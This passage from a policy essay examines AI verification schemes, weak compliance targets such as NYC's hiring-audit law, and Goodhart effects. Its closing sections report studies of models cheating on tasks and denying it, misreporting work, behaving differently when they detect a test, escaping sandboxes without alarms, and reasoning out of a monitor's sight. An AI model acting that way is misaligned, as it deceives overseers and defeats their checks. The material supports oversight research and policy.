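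In July the Chamber doubted that the state knew enough to write good standards. In August the Alliance complained that the state would be approving verifiers without a way to tell whether their standards were good. Both business groups can be right, because judging a standard takes much of the knowledge needed to write one. Licensing IVOs reduces the expertise a government needs, but the government still needs enough to judge the verifiers' standards.

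Virginia has moved more cautiously. Its law on IVOs (SB 384 and HB 797) directs state officials to study whether the model is feasible. It imposes no requirements, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, so the state has not yet defined an outcome.

### The federal definition of acceptable risk

A bill in Congress does define one. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Under the draft, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, and large developers would have to hire one twice a year to check their compliance and judge whether their safety frameworks were adequate. In July they introduced part of it as the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would move the licensing to a new under secretary in the Department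 of Commerce.

IVOs would judge very large developers against a standard that the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer would meet it by mitigating risk enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. As in California's SB 53, a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

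This is a real outcome, and Congress would set it, but the verifier would still have a lot to decide. Suppose an IVO expects a model to produce $200 billion in benefits and puts the chance that it kills a million people at 1 percent. If the IVO values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model passes. If another IVO puts the chance at 3 percent, the expected loss is $300 billion and the same model fails. Experts could easily disagree by that much about the chance of something that has never happened.

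The definition also sets no upper limit on risk. If a model were useful enough, even a 1 percent chance of a million deaths could be acceptable, which would surprise many people. Nor does the definition by itself require cheap improvements. A model whose benefits already outweighed its risks would meet it without a $1 million safeguard, even if that safeguard would remove almost all the danger. Federal officials could add stricter requirements by regulation, and they would be wise to do so.

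The bill has an IVO judge whether a developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate to achieve the outcome, so the IVO would mostly examine procedures and give an opinion on them. The developer must say how it will respond to that opinion, but the fines attached to this process cover failures such as refusing access, not falling short of the standard itself. A separate yearly audit would check whether the developer followed its framework. Separating the audit from the IVO's judgment should help, because a developer could follow its framework fully even if the framework is inadequate.

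| Law or bill | Who states the outcome | How precisely | Who writes the tests | Must developers take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, early version | The legislature | "Acceptable mitigation of risk" | The verifier | No |
| SB 813, June 2026 version | A state commission | Published standards, based on broad criteria | Mainly the commission | No |
| SB 813, final version | Nobody | Not stated | The verifier | No |
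| Virginia's law | Nobody yet | Not stated | Nobody yet | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Congress | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | The verifier, with federal approval | Yes, if very large |

"Very large" means revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI development over the previous three years.

Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO also loses its license if models it verified turn out to fall short of acceptable mitigation, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This is a good rule, but officials may seldom be able to use it, because catastrophes are rare. An IVO that wrongly passed a dangerous model could keep its license for years unless someone else noticed the danger. The bill also lets the under secretary order another assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings, and this power may matter more than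 the threat of losing a license after a disaster.

### Verifiers may compete by being lenient

Fathom expects competition to produce a "race to the top", in which developers seek verification because customers prefer safer systems. Competition could also favor the IVO that is easiest to satisfy, since the developer usually chooses and pays the verifier.

Car inspections show that private checkers can become more lenient when they compete for customers. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars, and were more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. The drivers wanted to pass, and the pollution affected other people. AI developers are in a similar position if the harm from a model falls mostly on people who aren't their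 customers.

A developer can benefit from choosing among verifiers even if none of them is corrupt. In the earlier example, a pass on the demanding test raised confidence from 60 percent to 92 percent, because only 10 percent of developers that missed the goal could pass. Suppose a developer can instead try up to five IVOs, each as strict as that test, and publish only a pass. If the IVOs' errors are independent, a developer that misses the goal has a 41 percent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9⁵), and nearly every developer that achieves the goal will pass. A pass then raises confidence to only 79 percent.

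The remedy is to make failed audits visible. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to publish them. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so a developer could not hide a bad report from regulators and try another IVO.

Rules about payment only partly protect a verifier's independence. California lets an IVO take money from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. But a verifier that fails a client may not get next year's contract, and a rule about this year's fee can't prevent that. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticized the AI evaluation industry, makes this argument in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) about the independence rules of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. He says the rules cannot stop companies from using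 future access to influence an evaluation, and that their check on employment misses pending job offers.

Taking the choice of verifier away from the developer would address the problem more directly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories had been choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their measurements repeated. The auditors' reports became more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution.

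An AI scheme could copy most of this. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to provide accreditation and funding, because AI safety claims still depend on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. Anthropic's policy proposals also include safeguards against developers shopping for lenient evaluators, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

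Repeat measurements are harder for AI than for smoke, because no meter gives the true level of risk. A regulator could instead send each IVO a few models with faults planted by researchers, as in the AuditBench experiments, and publish how many of the faults each IVO found. Customers and courts would then have some way to tell a strict IVO from a lenient one, and IVOs would have a reason to compete on accuracy. This test would work best for the kinds of fault researchers know how to plant.

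### Legal protection makes a false pass more costly

A voluntary scheme has to reward developers for joining, and protection from lawsuits is probably the most valuable reward a state can give. But that protection weakens one of a developer's incentives to fix dangers that the verifier didn't check.

Suppose a developer sees a 5 percent chance that a flaw in its model will lead to a $200 million court judgment, for an expected cost of $10 million. It can remove the flaw for $6 million, so it does. If a certificate halves the chance of losing in court, the expected cost drops to $5 million and the repair costs more than it saves. The flaw would injure victims just as badly, but the developer would bear less of the cost.

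Supporters of legal protection can answer that an IVO would require the repair before granting the certificate. That works for every danger the criteria cover, so the value of legal protection depends on the criteria. If the IVO's test missed the flaw, the certificate would leave the public less safe than having no certificate. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people."

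The final version of SB 813 is a sensible compromise. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the court that it passed the audit, and the victim can reply that the audit tested the wrong thing. The Business Software Alliance worries that courts will treat a missing audit as a sign of carelessness, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. It also complains that the law doesn't explain how a standard is "identified". The legislature could easily clarify both points.

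Under the FRONTIER Act, nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for a death or serious physical injury that its willful misconduct caused. Even then, the victim would need clear and convincing evidence. If a cyberattack destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the owners would have no claim against the IVO, even if it had lied about the model.

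Some immunity is reasonable, because few firms would take the work if an honest mistake could leave them bankrupt after a single catastrophe. But carelessness is a much more likely cause of a false pass than deliberate wrongdoing, and under this bill a careless IVO would face little risk of being held liable. The bill could instead hold IVOs liable for negligence up to a fixed amount that they could insure against. Insurers would then charge careless IVOs more, which would give all IVOs a financial reason to be strict.

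## Which AI rules can be satisfied without achieving their purpose?

Even a strict verifier can check only what a rule requires, and some rules require very little. A company can comply fully and honestly with such a rule and leave the original problem unchanged. New York City's law on automated hiring tools is a good example because both researchers and state officials have examined how it works in practice.

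### Local Law 144

Many employers use software to score, rank or filter job applicants. New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require bias audits of such software. The city enacted it in 2021 and put it into effect in July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must get the tool independently audited every year, publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool.

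The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate.

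Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This guideline, known as the four-fifths rule, is a rule of thumb and not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 requires the same calculation but sets no minimum ratio. If a tool advanced 30 percent of men and 3 percent of women, the employer could satisfy the audit requirement by publishing the ratio of 0.10, although it might be breaking other laws.

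The public could easily misunderstand what the law requires. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes early news reports saying that the law made companies prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

The law relies on publicity instead of a pass mark. Applicants are supposed to read the audits and avoid employers with biased tools, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer ones. But applicants have to find the audits. They would also need to know how the employer's human reviewers compare, and nobody has to publish that. A tool with a ratio of 0.75 might be an improvement on managers whose ratio is 0.60.

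### Looking for the audits

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits in late 2023 as a job applicant would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice about their tool. Only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City had posted an audit.

This doesn't prove that any particular employer broke the law, even though it looks like mass disobedience. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other factors. An employer that gave a tool's score and an interview equal weight would appear to be exempt, but not if it weighted the score 60% and the interview 40%.

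Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders can't see how much weight it gives the tool's score. An employer with no posted audit may not use a tool at all, may have decided that its tool is exempt, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Reid Skibell, a lawyer quoted by Law360, said employers can "unilaterally opt out".

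Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected from published audits were below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. Yet auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it.

Those clients may have made a sensible legal decision. A published ratio below 0.80 could help someone sue the employer under federal law, while the researchers estimated that an employer could owe the city at most $547,500 a year for not publishing. Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and 50 of the tools have a ratio below 0.80. If 45 of the 50 employers with good results publish them, and 5 of the 50 with bad results do, 90 percent of the published audits will have a ratio of at least 0.80.

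Published ratios can also be wrong because applicants often don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 300 of 1,000 men and 250 of 1,000 women, for a ratio of 0.83. If it also advanced 20 of another 200 applicants who left the question blank, and all 200 were women, the true ratio would be 0.75. Gerchick and colleagues examined all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024 and concluded that missing data could often conceal a ratio below four-fifths. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, which in practice mostly removes Indigenous applicants.

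The auditor also has a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the law leaves open how auditors get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An audit can exclude some periods of past data if it discloses this.

### When the state checked the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law in its first two years. The department had examined 32 companies and found one problem, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found 17 potential violations. These involved the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data they used and where the companies had posted the results,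 as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, explain. (Their firm sells these audits.)

The department mostly waited for complaints and received two in two years. Complaining was hard even for someone who knew about the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's information line never reached the department. The city told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

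The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and cited its limited resources. But all 32 companies it examined had already published audits, so it had little chance of finding such evidence and couldn't have caught an employer that had published nothing.

The department fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, including better reviews of audits. It declined to look for violations beyond those raised in complaints, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. The Comptroller thought the law allowed the department to look for violations on its own initiative, but Wright and colleagues had read it as giving the department no such power.

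Enforcement may now improve. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* described a department with a more aggressive commissioner, more money and staff, and a new research division, and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement should lead to more and better audits, but a ratio of 0.10 would still not violate Local Law 144.

### Benchmarks that rise as models improve

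A rule with a pass mark can be just as weak if developers would reach the mark anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond general ability.

The researchers started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics and medicine. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method, to find the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. This sum accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the scores, so they treated it as each model's overall capability. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings matched. The correlation can range from −100 percent, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100 percent, when they are identical.

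| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get past its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
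| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, students' math scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82 percent. Ren and colleagues found that roughly half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety.

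Suppose a scheme requires a score of 60 percent on TruthfulQA, and a developer's model scores 55. The developer could probably pass by training a larger model in the same way, with no extra safety work. The larger model might well repeat fewer misconceptions, which is a real benefit. But it would probably also know more about biological weapons, so a customer who took the pass to mean that the model was safer overall could be badly wrong.

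A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can still be useful. Researchers can use TruthfulQA, for example, to compare two training methods on the same model, since general capability then stays roughly constant. A low correlation isn't enough to make a benchmark good, because a test that measured nothing would also have one.

Sometimes a different formula solves the problem. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent of them are right. The Brier score, a common measure, reflects both calibration and accuracy, and across language models it had a 96 percent correlation with accuracy. Root mean squared calibration error measures only the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and its correlation with accuracy was 20 percent. A scheme meant to check calibration should use the second measure, since a developer could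 improve its Brier score just by building a more accurate model.

The exact correlations are out of date, because today's models are far more capable than any that Ren and colleagues tested. But the more recent findings about BBQ and reasoning ability show that the problem remains. Some safety tests have also become too easy to be useful targets. On most of HELM Safety's sets of harmful requests, most developers would meet a 90 percent pass mark without doing anything new.

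### Promises to the White House

Voluntary commitments can be even easier to meet, because companies may help decide what they mean. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and developing ways to identify AI-made images and sound.

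The July version applied to models more powerful overall than anything already on the market. A company that always stayed slightly behind the leaders could therefore have signed it and had very few obligations under it. In September the White House changed it to cover models more powerful than the company's own best.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 percent. A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments, since most of them didn't require it to publish anything.

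The high scores are more revealing about the wording:

- Companies did best on identifying AI-made images and sound, with an average of 92 percent. But half of the 16 didn't make models that produce images or sound, so they got credit for a promise that required nothing of them.
- All 16 got credit for joining a forum for sharing safety information, because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government.
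- All 16 reported what their models could do, which companies that want customers would do anyway.
- Meta got credit for "protecting children" because it worked with Thorn, a group that fights child sexual exploitation, even though encryption on Meta's platforms prevents anyone from detecting some of that exploitation.

The White House didn't say what would count as keeping a promise, so the researchers had to set the criteria themselves. For "empowering trust and safety teams", they looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to act, and only Google and Inflection qualified. If they had asked only whether a trust and safety team existed, more companies might have passed. The two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers.

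A more precise promise would be that the head of safety can delay any release, and that the company will report each year how often this happens. An outsider could check the report, and a company whose safety team had no real power would find it harder to claim it had kept the promise.

Protecting model weights was the weakest area, with an average score of 17 or 23 percent, depending on which of the paper's two scores for Palantir is used. Some companies may have good security that they sensibly don't describe in public, which is a reason to let a verifier inspect it privately. The commitments didn't provide for any verifier or penalty.

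### Five faults in weak targets

The same few faults explain most of what went wrong in these cases. All of them are visible before a rule takes effect.

| Fault | Example | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The company being checked decides whether the rule covers it | New York employers judge how much weight they give a tool | Base coverage on facts an outsider can confirm |
| Publishing counts as passing | Any impact ratio satisfies Local Law 144 | Set a minimum, or require a fix below a stated level |
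| The pass mark is below what companies already do | Every company already reported its models' abilities | Count how many would pass today before setting the mark |
| The score rises by itself | TruthfulQA scores improve with general capability | Compare each model with others of similar capability |
| Nothing follows from failure | The White House commitments had no penalties | Name who must act after a fail, and by when |

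Wright and colleagues suggest fixing the coverage problem in New York by applying the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, however the employer says it uses the result. California's SB 53 largely avoids this problem by covering developers according to their training compute and revenue, which outsiders have some chance of confirming. New York City has the same problem with its own software, because it relies on city agencies to say which AI tools they use (City & State, 2026).

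New York should settle which tools its law covers before it sets a minimum ratio. If it set a minimum of 0.80 and changed nothing else, an employer with a ratio of 0.70 could replace its tool. It could also cut the tool's weight in its decisions to 50 percent, declare itself exempt and stop publishing audits. If it chose the second option, the city would know less than it does now.

A fair objection to a fixed minimum is that it would often fail small employers by chance. Suppose 50 men and 50 women apply for a job, and an even-handed tool gives each of them a 30 percent chance of advancing. More than 40 percent of the time, luck alone will put one group's selection rate below four-fifths of the other's. A minimum would therefore need a statistical test that accounts for sample size, but this doesn't justify letting an employer with thousands of applicants publish a ratio of 0.10 and do nothing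 about it.

### Can a weak target be a useful start?

Defenders of modest rules argue that governments and companies have to learn to verify simple things before they can verify difficult ones. Wright and colleagues criticize Local Law 144 but accept part of this argument. They think the law's most likely benefit is that it makes employers pause to measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told them it had chosen not to use its tools for jobs in New York City.

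The law also created a market for auditors and made 116 audits available to researchers. Without those audits, nobody outside the companies would have known how much data was missing or how differently auditors worked. A stricter law might not have passed, or might have passed and then failed if the city had no auditors and no agreed method.

But working toward a weak target may not teach people the skills they need later. An auditor who calculates a hundred impact ratios gets better at calculating them, but doesn't necessarily learn to tell whether a tool picks the best candidates or why it rejects so many women. Companies that sell easy audits may also lobby against harder ones. And the city was slow to build its own capacity. The Comptroller found that the department had made little use of experts in the city's technology office who could have helped review the audits.

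The best test of this defense is whether the scheme becomes harder to satisfy over time. A legislature can schedule that from the start with a law that requires only publication for two years and then sets a minimum based on the results, unless lawmakers vote to stop it. Local Law 144 has no such schedule, and after more than three years it still has no minimum.

Other evidence would show whether the verifier has improved:

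- It can say how many companies the rule covers, not just how many have complied.
- It finds most of the problems that an independent reviewer finds in the same files. In New York the count was 1 against 17.
- Some companies fail, and they change their products as a result.

A city could do all this and still not reduce discrimination, so someone also has to measure hiring itself. Researchers could send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in details suggesting the applicant's race or sex, both in New York and in similar cities without such a law. If the gap in reply rates shrank faster in New York after the city tightened its rules, that would be good evidence that the law had started to achieve its purpose.

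## What happens to a measure once developers need to pass it?

Even a target with none of these faults can become unreliable. A test score may track safety well while researchers use it only to compare models, and much less well once a license, a lawsuit or a sales contract depends on it, because developers then have a reason to raise the score by whatever method is easiest.

### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, described this problem in 1975. He was writing about monetary policy, where relationships that economists had found in past data broke down when governments used them to set policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, quotes his remark that any such relationship "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized a shorter version in 1997: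 "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018) identified four ways this can happen, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarizes. The examples here are hypothetical.

| Variant | How the measure fails | Example in AI verification |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is partly noise, so the top scorers are partly lucky | A regulator licenses the 5 best of 50 models on a safety test, and most of them score lower when tested again |
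| Extremal | The link to the goal holds in the usual range and breaks outside it | Developers that run 100 tests find more faults than those that run 10, so a scheme demands 10,000, and nobody has time to read the results |
| Causal | The measure goes along with the goal but doesn't bring it about | Cautious companies tend to have large safety teams, so a scheme requires large teams, and reckless companies hire people and ignore them |
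| Adversarial | Someone raises the measure on purpose without serving the goal | A developer trains its model on leaked test questions |

The regressional kind is the easiest to correct. If real differences in safety account for half the variance in test scores, a model that scores 20 points above average is probably only about 10 points above average in safety, and a regulator can discount the score to match. The extremal kind is more dangerous because it often comes without warning. The heart drugs in the CAST trial are an example of the causal kind. Only the adversarial kind requires anyone to act in bad faith, so a scheme with only honest developers would still face the other three.

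In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat a score as the true goal plus an error, and prove that the effect of pushing the score higher depends on how common extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the score higher stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, add a benign form. Suppose safety G and error ξ are independent, both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution with an average of zero, and safety varies more than the error does. For a high pass mark m on the score M = G + ξ, the average safety of the models that pass is roughly:

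E[G | M > m] ≈ m × Var(G) / [Var(G) + Var(ξ)]

If safety has three times the variance of the error, about three quarters of a very high score reflects safety and the rest is error. Raising the pass mark keeps selecting safer models, although the top models' scores become less and less useful for identifying the safest one.

This changes if a few errors can be enormous. In one case Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze, the largest errors tend to occur where the goal is least achieved, and average achievement of the goal falls toward zero as the pass mark rises. In a verification scheme, an enormous error means a shortcut that gives an unsafe model an excellent score. A verifier should therefore examine an extremely good result more closely before passing the model.

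### Why a strong reward can do worse than a weak one

A reward can backfire even if the developer doesn't cheat. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), a paper about how employers should pay people whose jobs have several parts. Their model also fits a developer that divides its safety work between two tasks: m, which raises the score on an official test, and u, which deals with dangers the test doesn't cover, for example by looking for new methods of attack.

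The scheme gives the developer a reward b for each unit of m, in the form of sales, a license or legal protection. It can't reward u because it can't measure it. The developer chooses m and u to maximize:

b × m − C(m, u)

C is the cost of the effort. The same people do both kinds of work, so more of one makes the other more costly. A simple cost function with this property is:

C(m, u) = ½m² + ½u² + ½mu − 6m − 6u

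The term ½mu represents the competition between the tasks. The last two terms are there because the staff care about safety and would do some of both kinds of work with no reward. Setting the two derivatives of the developer's payoff to zero gives m + ½u = 6 + b and u + ½m = 6. For rewards up to 6, the solution is:

m = 4 + 4b/3 and u = 4 − 2b/3

Suppose that safety requires both kinds of work, so that its level is m × u.

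| Reward (b) | Measured work (m) | Unmeasured work (u) | Safety (m × u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The strongest reward produces the most total work and the highest test score, but no safety. A weak reward does slightly better than no reward.

Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best reward in general, after allowing for the cost of the work:

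b* = [Vₘ − Vᵤ × (Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ)] / [1 + rσ²(Cₘₘ − Cₘᵤ² / Cᵤᵤ)]

Vₘ and Vᵤ are the benefits of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work. The Cs with two subscripts are second derivatives of the cost function, and Cₘᵤ shows how strongly the tasks compete. The developer's risk aversion is r, and the noise in the test is σ². In the example, Cₘᵤ / Cᵤᵤ is ½, so if a unit of unmeasured work is worth more than twice a unit of measured work, it is best to offer no reward. The best reward is also weaker when the test is noisier.

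This result depends on staff who would do the unmeasured work for their own reasons. Without the last two terms of the cost function, the developer would do none of that work, however large the reward, and only measuring it would help. It would be rash to assume that staff at every AI company care enough to do it, or that their managers will always let them.

Even so, the model strengthens the case against giving full legal immunity for passing one narrow test. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest separating jobs that are easy to measure from jobs that aren't. A developer could pay one team to meet the official target and another to search for unknown dangers, and the second team's budget wouldn't depend on the test score.

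### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In the multitask model, the developer does the measured work honestly and neglects the rest. Volkswagen cheated on the measured work itself by selling cars that limited their emissions properly only during the test.

American regulators certified cars in a laboratory, where the wheels turned on rollers and the driver followed a published schedule of speeds. On September 18, 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in about 482,000 diesel cars that recognized this test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges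 in the United States and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. In a 2014 report for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), they wrote that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit and another 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that a diesel could meet the standard on the road.

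Regulators then changed what they tested. The EPA announced that it would add tests under other driving conditions and would not tell manufacturers which ones. From September 2017, the European Union required new car models to pass a test on real roads as well as the laboratory test. The first road limit for nitrogen oxides was 168 milligrams per kilometer, 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80.

The looser limit for road tests was partly a concession to the manufacturers, but a lenient limit can achieve more than a strict one if it applies to a better measure. The ICCT had found in 2014 that new European diesels emitted about seven times the laboratory limit on the road. A car that just met the looser limit on the road would therefore pollute about 70 percent less than a typical car that had met the stricter limit in the laboratory.

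### AI models that recognize a test

AI models can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to do so. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (2026) that the most advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested and adjust their behavior. The 25 experts AISI interviewed disagreed about how much anyone can learn from staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave.

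A small experiment shows how much can depend on a single sentence. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave two Anthropic models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. In some runs the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. (An agent is an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs.)

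| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

If a scheme allowed cheating in up to 10 percent of runs, Fable 5.2 would pass only with the line. peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models across a wider set of tasks. But peralice found that in some runs that had looked honest, the model had misreported what its solution did.

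Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look better. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, a study from OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with real use on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models made the right decision less often in the tests than in comparable real situations.

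Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling them only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them its purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the scores substantially in opposite directions. This may also explain peralice's result, since the added line identified the test as a benchmark and hinted at what it measured.

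A model's score on such a test therefore depends partly on how it behaves and partly on how well it predicts what the examiner wants. This can make the score too high or too low, so a verifier can't correct for it by making every pass mark slightly stricter. The verifier has to measure how much each model's behavior differs between tests and real use. OpenAI has started to track this difference, but outside verifiers usually lack the records of real use they would need to do the same.

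Cheating can also make a model look more capable than it is, because a verifier who counts only completed tasks can't tell which ones the model completed by cheating. AISI tested five leading models on hacking tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most of them denied it when asked. AISI calls its detected rates lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases. One test was impossible to solve because AISI had set it up wrongly. During that test, a model tried to get into AISI's testing systems from an outside service and set off a security alert.

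### Reading a model's reasoning

If a model's behavior in tests is a poor guide, a verifier could read its reasoning instead. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in text called a chain of thought. Developers often have a second AI model monitor this text and the first model's actions, and raise an alarm if something looks wrong. A scheme could require such a monitor and treat a long record without alarms as a pass.

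That pass is becoming less informative. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's December 2 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the main figures.

In one experiment, AISI had models answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with at most about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. A clean chain of thought is weaker evidence about a model that can do this, because the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

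In another test, AISI instructed models to try to escape simulated sandboxes, closed environments that restrict what a program can reach. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alarm and so left a clean record, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models.

These figures don't show how often a model would try to escape in real use. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model refused to try in 64 percent of runs. The 45 percent figure excludes those refusals. Across all runs, about 16 percent ended in an undetected escape. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

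Models also seem to detect that someone may be reading their output. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew about a monitor.

Part of the reason may be how developers improve models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning and how well they can control what they write, both of which make their reasoning harder to monitor. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at reasoning without writing it down, as were models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought.

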